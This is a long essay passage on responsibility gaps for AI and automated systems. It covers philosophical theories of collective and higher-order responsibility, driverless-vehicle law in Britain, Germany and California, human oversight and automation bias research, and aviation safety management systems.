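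Their example of a gap is two friends who forgot to agree on where to meet. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had a choice that made this less likely, so neither is responsible for it. The managers' vote is an example of fragmentation. Asha is responsible for both findings, Bruno only for the finding that the agent was tested, and Chen only for the finding that it was contained. (The theorem applies to this vote if we treat the four possible pairs of findings as different outcomes. It doesn't cover a single choice between releasing the agent and holding it back.)

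The result implies only that every procedure without a dictator allows some combination of choices that leaves a gap in responsibility or fragments it. It still allows many votes that cause neither problem. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to gaps, because a gap could let culpable managers escape responsibility after a disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak. When responsibility is fragmented, people can disagree about how much each fragment weighs. Bruno might say that calling an agent tested is less serious than calling it contained, and Chen might say the opposite, but the customers who lost their records would at least have somebody to question.

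### Responsibility for nobody being responsible

Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a stricter definition in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. A person is responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. If the three managers vote at the same time, none of them is responsible in this sense, because the other two could have outvoted her on both conditions.

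Suppose instead that they vote openly, first Asha, then Bruno, then Chen. By Chen's turn, Asha and Bruno have both voted that the agent was tested, but they have split on containment. Chen can now guarantee that the agent stays back, so Chen alone is responsible, despite having voted that the agent was untested. If Chen votes first, Bruno second and Asha last, Bruno and Asha are both responsible and Chen is not. Fixing an order closes the gap here, but it makes responsibility depend on that order.

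In other cases, no one is responsible even though the decisions are made in order. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how many US states decide whether to spare a prisoner on death row. A clemency board votes first, and the prisoner lives only if both the board and the governor agree. Suppose the board refuses and the state executes an innocent man. By the strict definition, neither the board nor the governor is responsible. The governor could not have overruled the board, and the board could not have guaranteed the man's survival because the governor might still have refused.

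Higher-order responsibility is meant to deal with such cases. If the board had supported the petition, the governor could have saved the man and would have been responsible for not doing so. By refusing, the board created a gap in which nobody was responsible for the outcome, and it is responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. There can also be a gap at the second level, which somebody may be responsible for at the third level, and so on. They prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing what the earlier ones did, then whenever something goes wrong at least one of them is responsible at level *n* or lower. Checking whether a given number of levels is enough gets computationally harder with each level added.

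The board's case is a weak example of higher-order responsibility. The board refused to save an innocent man, and most people would call it responsible for his death without mentioning levels. Here, higher-order responsibility partly repairs a gap that the strict definition created. It works better in another of their examples, in which nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair never assigned it. No reviewer neglected an assignment, so the failure is the chair's. A company fails in the same way if it never asks anyone to check whether its agents are contained.

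Jiang and Naumov also note that many procedures without a dictator leave neither a gap nor more than one responsible person. This is compatible with the theorem about dictators because Braham and van Hees use a weaker definition of responsibility and consider people responsible for different features of an outcome.

### Whether an organisation can be responsible

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the ferry company, yet after long legal proceedings no one bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) thinks this happened because the law focused on individual responsibility and did not treat the company itself as responsible.

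List first argues that some organisations are agents. An agent has beliefs and goals, and acts on its beliefs to pursue its goals. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by attributing goals to it, and if our best explanations need such goals, we have a provisional reason to think they are real. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because attributing a goal to them as a group explains nothing. The vote with three conditions makes it easier to accept that a company can be an agent, because the company acts on the judgement that its AI agent is ready even though none of its managers believes this.

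Being an agent is not enough for responsibility, since animals are agents too. List also requires an organisation to have the usual control and knowledge, and to be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgements. A well-run company can meet these three requirements. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can challenge its conduct and expect a reasoned answer. List warns that wanting somebody to blame doesn't make an organisation responsible, just as a hurricane isn't at fault for flattening a town merely because no human is.

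On List's view, a member of the company is responsible, as well as the company, if she knowingly carried out the decision, authorised it or designed the way the organisation works. The three managers authorised the release, and whoever wrote the voting rule designed the procedure that led to it.

Some philosophers doubt that group agents exist. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) counters List and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals align their intentions with one another. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but think that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. List replies that a company's agency can differ from that of its members, as the votes suggest. This dispute matters less for the ferry company than for an agent with no human members, because on both Porter's view and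 List's, one can demand an explanation from the company and require it to change its procedures.

### Whether the same reasoning reaches AI systems

List thinks that it does, at least in principle. In his view, responsibility depends on what an agent can do, whatever it is made of. He suggests regarding a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can meet the three requirements, he sees no reason why software could never meet them. In 2021 he did not think that truly responsible AI systems existed yet. Language models can now discuss right and wrong at length, but developers can train them to give good answers about ethics, so the answers alone do not show that moral judgements guide what a model does.

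Porter and colleagues would reply that a company, unlike an AI system, has members who can choose to act differently. List acknowledges this difference and accepts that a company may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do, but he argues that software might do so by another mechanism. His argument defends the possibility of a responsible machine but does not show that anybody has built one.

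Sparrow's objection, that we can blame only what we can make suffer, fits poorly with blaming companies. A company has no feelings of its own, so the objection would also excuse the ferry operator. Anyone who wants to blame companies but not machines needs a different reason, and the more promising one is that machines have no human members.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be responsible, or if its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group plausibly fills the responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible.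 If so, a contract that assigns responsibility for a machine does not by itself make the arrangement fair.

### What social responsibility asks

Much of an organisation's responsibility concerns what it does before anything goes wrong. Ryan and colleagues point to the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires organisations to protect their staff and anyone else their activities may affect. Organisations that fail to do so can face criminal penalties. Ryan and colleagues also recommend a culture in which staff can report incidents without fear of blame. In the payments example, the engineer who removed the spending limit might have told someone in time if the organisation had had such a culture.

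Ryan and colleagues note that when an organisation has done all this well, it may be unfair to hold the developers responsible for an accident. But the society that permitted the technology also made a choice. Suppose that driverless taxis killed 60 people a year in a country where human drivers would have killed 100 on the same trips. There would be a strong case for allowing the taxis, but the 60 might include a pedestrian who had never used one and whom any human driver would have seen. Her death would result partly from a decision to make other people safer, and the people who licensed the taxis would owe her family an explanation.

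Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* distinguishes diffuse collectives from those that are agents, and separates causal and moral responsibility from prospective responsibility, which concerns what a collective ought to do. The general public is diffuse, so it would make little sense to assign it duties, but a government can make decisions and so can have duties. It should say openly how much risk it accepts and for what benefit, check whether the real risk stays within that limit, and make sure that the same neighbourhoods do not bear most of it. It should also help people who get hurt, even if nobody was at fault. List would add that it should decide which settings count as high-stakes, and permit powerful organisations to operate there only if their procedures make them fit to answer for what they do.

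### Mapping a collision at sea

Porter and colleagues at the University of York developed a method for analysing responsibility in a particular accident. They start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and ask what each part means. The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. An asterisk marks the outputs of AI systems to distinguish them from human choices. "Responsible" may refer to cause, role, legal liability or moral responsibility.

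Their main example is fictional. An operator on shore is steering a cargo ship with nobody on board and sees that it will hit a crewed ship unless it changes course. Before the operator can act, the connection fails and the cargo ship switches to autonomous operation. It is raining heavily, salt coats the camera lenses, and the software can't classify the other ship in time. The crew of the other ship expect the cargo ship to follow the rules for avoiding collisions and realise too late that it won't, and several of them die.

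The analysis starts with one occurrence, here the fatal collision, and traces its causes. It then covers the tasks and duties of everyone involved, their possible legal liability, and finally their moral responsibility. For the main actors, the answers on moral responsibility and fault are roughly as follows.

| Actor | Part in the collision | What matters for blame |
|---|---|---|
| Communications provider | The link to the shore failed | Whether it maintained the service properly |
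| Remote operator | Sent no signal to change course | Had no working link, but may have been able to raise an alarm |
| Ship's owner | Left the cameras badly maintained | Could probably foresee that this made a collision more likely |
| Ship's manufacturer | Decided that the collision-avoidance system was safe to use | Whether it could foresee that some obstacles would defeat the software |
| Collision-avoidance system | Did not classify the other ship or trigger a change of course | Has tasks but no duties, so the inquiry must continue to people and institutions |

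The operator's case shows the value of judging each occurrence separately. The operator had no control over the missing signal and so is not to blame for it, but may have breached a duty by failing to warn the other crew. An investigator who asked only whether the operator was responsible for the collision might excuse or condemn the operator for both.

Liability and blame can fall on different parties. Tracing the software's failure to a particular person could be very difficult, so a lawyer may prefer to base a claim on the dirty cameras. In the example, the manufacturer is liable for a defective product, regardless of how much the owner is to blame.

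Porter and colleagues don't try to calculate how much responsibility each actor has. They also leave out regulators to keep the diagrams manageable, although they ask whether regulators should have made clear how much uncertainty is acceptable in such software. Their example is easier than Tom's because somebody neglected the cameras. If the lenses had been clean and a freak wave had hidden the other ship, a diagram of the accident would include many causes and duties but perhaps no failure.

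### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy there is no legitimate way to divide up responsibility. They consider groups in which people and AI systems influence one another in a loop. In a hospital, for example, a diagnostic model might pass its findings to a second model that recommends treatments, and a physician might review the recommendations and send corrections back to the first model. Any division of responsibility for an outcome has to satisfy four axioms:

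1. *Attributability*: an agent has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
2. *Foreseeability Bound*: an agent's share is no greater than the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
3. *Non-Vacuity*: at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares of all the agents add up to 1.

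Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI system's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that if the least autonomous AI system in a loop of people and AI systems scores *a*, nobody in the loop can foresee its joint result with a probability above 1 − *a*, because part of what the AI systems do depends on information that the others can't see.

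The rest of the proof is short. They choose an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so by Attributability nobody else has a share. By the Foreseeability Bound, each member's share is at most 1 − *a*, so all the shares together come to at most *k*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible whenever

*a* > 1 − 1/*k*.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. Non-Vacuity plays no part in the contradiction.

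The hospital loop has three members, so its threshold is about 0.667, and in the paper's example *a* is 0.175. In an invented trading firm with the same threshold, *a* is 0.621. If *a* rose to 0.7, the shares could total at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. The predicted threshold also held in all 3,000 groups generated randomly by computer, but the paper acknowledges that this tests the model's consistency and not whether it describes real systems. The theorem doesn't apply where there is no loop, such as when officials review an AI system's drafts and nothing goes back to it.

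A critic should reject the Foreseeability Bound axiom first. Suppose that a driver runs a red light, knowing that there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, and hits a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully. The bound limits the driver's share of responsibility to 1%, but nobody else could reasonably take the other 99%. The axioms therefore conflict even in an ordinary road accident, with no AI system and no loop. A driver who knowingly takes a small chance of killing someone can be fully to blame if they had no good reason to take it.

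Completeness is also doubtful if, as Kiener argued, each person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom partly by citing the legal rule that each of several defendants can be liable for the whole loss they caused together, but under that rule the shares add up to more than 1. Treating shares as parts of a whole also has the odd result that larger loops are easier to govern, since the threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. Thompson, by contrast, worried that adding people makes responsibility harder to assign.

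The shares go to AI systems as well as people. In the hospital loop, the physician's share is at most 82.5%, so software bears at least 17.5% of the responsibility, even though the system is well below the threshold. If software can't be morally responsible, as Porter and colleagues hold, its share is also a responsibility gap.

Finally, the proof leaves out everyone outside the loop, including the company that designed the loop and the executive who approved its use. It assumes they can't affect the outcome it considers, but a company that can switch the loop off or change its instructions can affect what the loop does. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. On List's view of organisations, a hospital could then be responsible for what its physicians and software did together, even if no physician could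 have predicted it.

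## Naming a person or company to answer for the machine

Lawmakers can appoint a person or company to answer for an act that no human performed. Britain, Germany and California have all done this for driverless vehicles, but they differ on who must answer and for what.

### Who the law appoints

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will divide the driver's old responsibilities among up to three parties. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle remains able to drive itself safely and legally. This entity will probably be the company that built the car or its software. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and it will be named in a public register.

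A vehicle making a journey with nobody on board who could take over also needs a licensed operator to notice problems and deal with them. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, gives maintenance, passengers in difficulty and emergencies as examples. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills somebody.

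Other vehicles will need a person in the driving seat. While the car drives itself, this person is the "user-in-charge" and has immunity from offences arising from how it drives. She must hold a licence, stay awake and sober, and remain in the seat, but she doesn't have to watch the road. She is still responsible for unpaid tolls and for walking away from a badly parked car. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it isn't authorised to, or if the car signals her to take over and the time allowed runs out.

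Most of this is not yet in force. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the whole Act to apply from late 2027. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft in October 2026, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Permits for driverless passenger services have existed since 15 May 2026, but Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service on 3 September without one. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that their cars have ordinary private hire licences, so a licensed driver sits at the wheel and is legally responsible throughout the journey. At the time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

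An amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, created the role of technical supervisor. The supervisor is a person, not a company, and usually works outside the vehicle. She doesn't have to watch it constantly. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a parked lorry blocks the lane and passing it would mean crossing a solid line, the vehicle must stop safely and suggest a manoeuvre. The supervisor checks the data and decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. She must also switch the vehicle off when it signals that this is necessary. The vehicle's owner must ensure that somebody performs these tasks.

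California deals mainly with the company that holds the permit, which its rules call the manufacturer. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. (A background paper for a legislative hearing, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), puts the start in January, but the DMV's memo is explicit about July.)

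### One illegal U-turn

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and spoke to a company representative through the car's speakers. According to Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, they issued no ticket because there was no driver, and the department said its citation books had no box for "robot". The consequences of the same U-turn would now depend on where it happened.

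| Vehicle | Who answers for the U-turn | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| London robotaxi today | The licensed driver in the seat | The usual penalties for a motorist |
| British car with a user-in-charge, once authorised | The self-driving entity | An order to fix the fault or compensate people, a financial penalty, or loss of authorisation |
| British car with nobody in charge, once authorised | The self-driving entity, unless the operator's failure was the whole cause | The same, or sanctions against the operator |
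| German driverless vehicle | The supervisor or owner, but only for breaching a duty of their own | A fine for that person, or action against the vehicle's approval |
| Californian robotaxi | The manufacturer | A notice with no set fine, and possibly limits on its permit |

The British rules avoid the problem of the missing driver by defining a "traffic infraction" as anything a vehicle does that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. The regulator must assume that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary person's state of mind. A banned U-turn therefore counts, because a human driver would be guilty whatever she was thinking, but an offence that requires proof of intention does not. The regulator does not need to show that anyone had the knowledge that Matthias could not find. In return, the company faces regulatory sanctions rather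 than a criminal conviction for bad driving.

The German supervisor role leaves more of the gap open. An ordinary traffic fine in Germany requires a person who acted intentionally or negligently. A supervisor who approved the U-turn when she should have refused meets that requirement. If the software made the turn without requesting approval, she had no part in it, and the owner is at fault only if he neglected a duty such as maintenance. If he neglected nothing, the authorities can still act against the vehicle's approval, but they have nobody to hold responsible for the turn itself, even though a supervisor was appointed.

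In California, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or gives it to the company's representative. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. If it doesn't, it may lose its permit. The California State Assembly paper points out that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and that it is unclear how they could check that the notice arrived. The regulator's record of a company's violations therefore depends largely on the company reporting them.

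This weakness is serious because California has already had a dispute about a company's honesty. In October 2023, a taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. In Britain, it will be a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold what it must provide. An individual can go to prison for up to five years, or up to 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

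Parking tickets show that having somebody to fine may not change much. The registered owner pays them, so nobody has to identify the driver. Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and paid $957,008, or about $115 a ticket, according to city figures relayed in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The company received almost as many tickets in the first six and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025. A growing fleet may explain the increase, but fines of this size evidently did not stop the company from parking illegally.

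Restricting the service is a stronger measure. Until this year, the DMV's only formal option was to suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. The rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also let the DMV limit a fleet's size or where, how fast and in what weather it operates. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the cars had done so again despite an earlier restriction and corrective work after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Ticketing one driver could not have had the same effect, because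 the fault was in software that the whole fleet shares.

### Meaningful human control

Regulators can pressure a company only after they know something is wrong, and many people would like a human in control before then. In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats began to demand "meaningful human control". They wanted to rule out arrangements in which a soldier presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon is about to attack.

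*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, the presence of road workers is a reason to stay out of a closed lane, so a car that tracks this reason stays out when workers are there. Waymo's cars drove into the construction zones, although nobody at the company wanted them to.

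The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. This person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

A car could meet both conditions with no human on board. Having a safety driver doesn't guarantee either condition, since the car could fail both if it doesn't respond to road workers and the driver doesn't know this. A car can also meet one condition without the other. Suppose an engineer knows that the software can't recognise closed ramps and releases it anyway. The harm traces back to her, so it is easy to say who is to blame, but the car still doesn't track the reason to stay off the ramp, and the road workers are no safer.

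Deciding which reasons are relevant is difficult. A passenger who is late for a train has a reason for the car to hurry, while a child on the pavement is a reason for it to slow down. The car can't do both, so someone has to decide which reason matters more before anyone can say whether the car is under control. Tracking also comes in degrees. Every vehicle will sometimes fail, and the conditions don't specify how much failure is too much. They do imply that an appointment alone can't create control. If the person a company names doesn't understand the system, its behaviour doesn't trace back to her in the required sense.

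### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

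One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve was stuck open and coolant was escaping, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators believed the valve had closed, and their actions made the situation worse. Many people then attributed the accident to human error, although the control room had misled the operators. The conviction of the Uber safety driver in Arizona fits the same pattern, except that she was negligent. Elish's point applies even to a negligent operator, as long as she takes a much larger share of the blame than her share of control would justify.

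There is some experimental evidence that people distribute blame this way. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared the driving and a pedestrian died. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one. When both had, they blamed the machine less. A safety driver's job is to correct the machine's mistakes, so whenever the car makes a dangerous mistake and she fails to correct it, an observer can say that both made a mistake.

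### How well people supervise machines

Supervising a machine that rarely fails is hard. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. The task was duller than supervising a car, but easier in one respect, because the watchers knew exactly what to look for.

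A user-in-charge doesn't need to be vigilant, but she has to resume driving when the car signals her to. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a motorway simulator and asked them to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. The slowest times were 25.8 and 21 seconds, respectively. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping allows at least 10 seconds, enough for most of these drivers but not all. The UK government has not yet decided whether to set a minimum.

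The British Act gives some protection to drivers who are slow to take over. The vehicle must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond in time, and if it fails to do so and an offence results, the user keeps her immunity. But a user who claims immunity must normally prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time to take over had not run out. The evidence will probably be in data the car recorded, so her defence may depend on getting that data.

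Even attentive supervisors may trust the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists assessed 82% of the images correctly when the supplied rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

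Training does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, which suggests that they did not catch and correct every error. The trial was small and used written cases, but the errors would not necessarily be easier to notice with real patients, since a busy clinic leaves less time to check.

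Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to catch mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they carried out without the system. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the fall.

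People who use software agents change how they supervise them as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to step in when it matters instead of approving every step. The figures don't show how many harmful actions users missed, so we can't tell from them whether experienced users supervise better.

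None of this means that supervisors are useless. If a machine makes a dangerous error on a fraction *e* of occasions and its supervisor catches a fraction *c* of these errors, the fraction of occasions on which an error gets through is

*e*(1 − *c*).

Suppose the machine errs once in 100 trips and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so one trip in 1,000 goes wrong. If the developer makes the machine ten times more reliable, and the supervisor gets bored and catches only half of the errors, one trip in 2,000 goes wrong. Passengers are twice as safe, but the supervisor now misses 50% of the errors instead of 10%. If courts judge her by the share of errors she misses, she will look much more negligent because the machine has improved.

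### What the EU requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for benefits. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

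These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Driverless cars are mostly outside these provisions because the EU regulates them under separate rules for approving vehicles.

The requirements that overseers have authority and a way to stop the system would help many of the people Elish describes. The requirement on automation bias is weaker. Article 14 says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system, but the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and still accepted bad advice. A provider could meet the requirement with a warning in the manual that has little effect on what overseers do.

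Green (2022) makes a more general criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He argues that such policies can make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to use flawed algorithms. He proposes that an agency should first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. This puts the burden on those who chose the system rather than on the official who has to check it. An agency could gather the evidence with experiments like those on radiologists and doctors, but this would be expensive for minor decisions, where a simple right of appeal might be enough.

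### When an appointment gives somebody power

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, describe a responsibility gap as a mismatch between a person's formal responsibility and their actual control. They argue that somebody must have both decisive control and an informed understanding of what the system does. They compare what the software does with each person's role and turn any mismatches into requirements before anyone builds the system. In a small trial, experts rated the resulting documents higher on average than those from an older method on six of seven measures of quality. Most of the participants were students, and nobody has tested the method on an industrial project.

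This view helps in judging appointments. The London safety driver can see the road and brake, so she has some control over what her car does in the next few seconds. She can reasonably be asked to answer for a red light that she had plenty of time to notice, but not for a swerve too sudden for any human to react to. A rule that makes her responsible for the whole journey does not distinguish between these cases, although a court might.

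Remote staff can have the right powers but be too few to use them. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes on 1,593 occasions. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. If each stop had needed five minutes of a staff member's attention, the staff would have had about 133 hours of work in one evening. California now requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, and remote staff must be able to immobilise a vehicle. The British government has asked for evidence on how many vehicles one remote assistant should support, which will affect how much control remote staff have in practice.

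Britain's Act also contains a more promising kind of appointment. A company may have to nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information it gives the regulator. If the company commits an offence by giving false information, she commits it too, unless she can prove that she took all reasonable precautions. Unlike the general whom Champagne and Tonkens want to sign a "blank check" for an autonomous weapon, she answers for the accuracy of documents, which she can check, and not for everything the vehicles do. She also has a strong reason to refuse to sign if the engineers won't show her their data. This works only if the company lets her see the data and accepts her refusals, and a junior employee might find it hard to insist on either. The Act reduces this danger by making senior managers guilty as well if they consent to the offence or connive in it.

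The company can usually do the most to prevent the next accident. After the construction-zone incidents, the DMV could ask Waymo what it had changed since May and keep its cars off the freeways until the agency was satisfied. Asking a safety driver the same thing would be pointless, because she can stop one car but can't change the software that drives the others.

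## How a safety management system works, from aviation to driverless cars

A company can fix a fault across its whole fleet only after it finds the fault and someone with the power to act hears about it. Airlines faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed, and they now deal with it through a safety management system, which is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk, checking the controls and learning from failures. New international rules will require something similar from companies that make automated driving systems.

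### From equipment to organisations

Early air safety rules mostly covered equipment. Aircraft crashed because engines failed or wings broke, so governments set standards for engines and wings, and such accidents became rarer. From the 1970s, safety efforts focused more on the crew, and airlines trained pilots to share the work and question each other's decisions.

A crash at Dryden, Ontario, in March 1989 showed what both approaches could miss. An Air Ontario jet took off with snow and ice on its wings and crashed into trees beyond the runway, killing 24 of the 69 people on board. The captain had chosen to take off, but Virgil Moshansky, the judge who led the public inquiry, also asked why a competent captain would do this. The rules prohibited de-icing with an engine running, and shutting down both engines would have stranded the plane, because the small auxiliary engine that normally restarts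 them was out of order and Dryden had no ground equipment that could do the job. The airline had sent a plane with this fault, in winter, to an airport that could not restart its engines, so retraining the captain would have left the next one in the same position.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards that governments impose on airlines, airports and manufacturers. In the 2000s it began adding safety management duties to its existing standards, and from 2005 Canada required its airlines to have safety management systems. By 2010 the duties were spread across six annexes to the treaty on civil aviation, and a conference that year recommended putting them in one place. ICAO did this in *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2013), which its council adopted in February 2013 and which applied from that November. According to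 ICAO, it was the first new annex in over 30 years.

Annex 19 extended the duties to companies that design and build aircraft. The rules about equipment remained in force, and ICAO describes compliance with existing standards as the foundation of governments' safety programmes.

Some governments were slow to require safety management systems. The United States did not require them of aircraft manufacturers until 2024, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, says business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots.

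### The four components

ICAO divides a safety management system into four components, which are policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

The policy states what the organisation is trying to achieve and who is responsible for what. Most importantly, it names the accountable executive, a single senior person, usually the chief executive, who answers for the system and controls the money it needs. She can delegate the work but still answers for it. A safety manager runs the system from day to day and should be able to reach her without going through the departments whose work he criticises. Blame requires both control and knowledge. The accountable executive has control from the start, and much of the rest of the system exists to give her the knowledge.

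Risk management means finding hazards, estimating the risk from each, and reducing any risk that is too high. ICAO's safety management manual includes a sample table for rating risks, with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. The table classes each combination as acceptable, tolerable if the organisation manages the risk, or intolerable. ICAO expects each organisation to adapt the table to its own work.

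Assurance means checking whether the controls work once people are using them. It covers audits, monitoring everyday operations and managing change. A new aircraft type, a new supplier or a smaller crew can invalidate an old risk assessment, so the organisation is supposed to repeat the assessment before making the change.

Promotion covers training and communication. It is meant to build a safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people treat risk when nobody is checking on them. When a mechanic delays a flight over a doubtful part, other mechanics will notice whether he gets thanked or gets a worse shift.

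An organisation can have all four components on paper and still be dangerous. Kroll and colleagues warn that risk management can become an end in itself, with staff performing the activities without reducing the risk. They think it can help to give safety staff senior roles and to create incentives that protect people who habitually look for what is wrong.

### One hazard report

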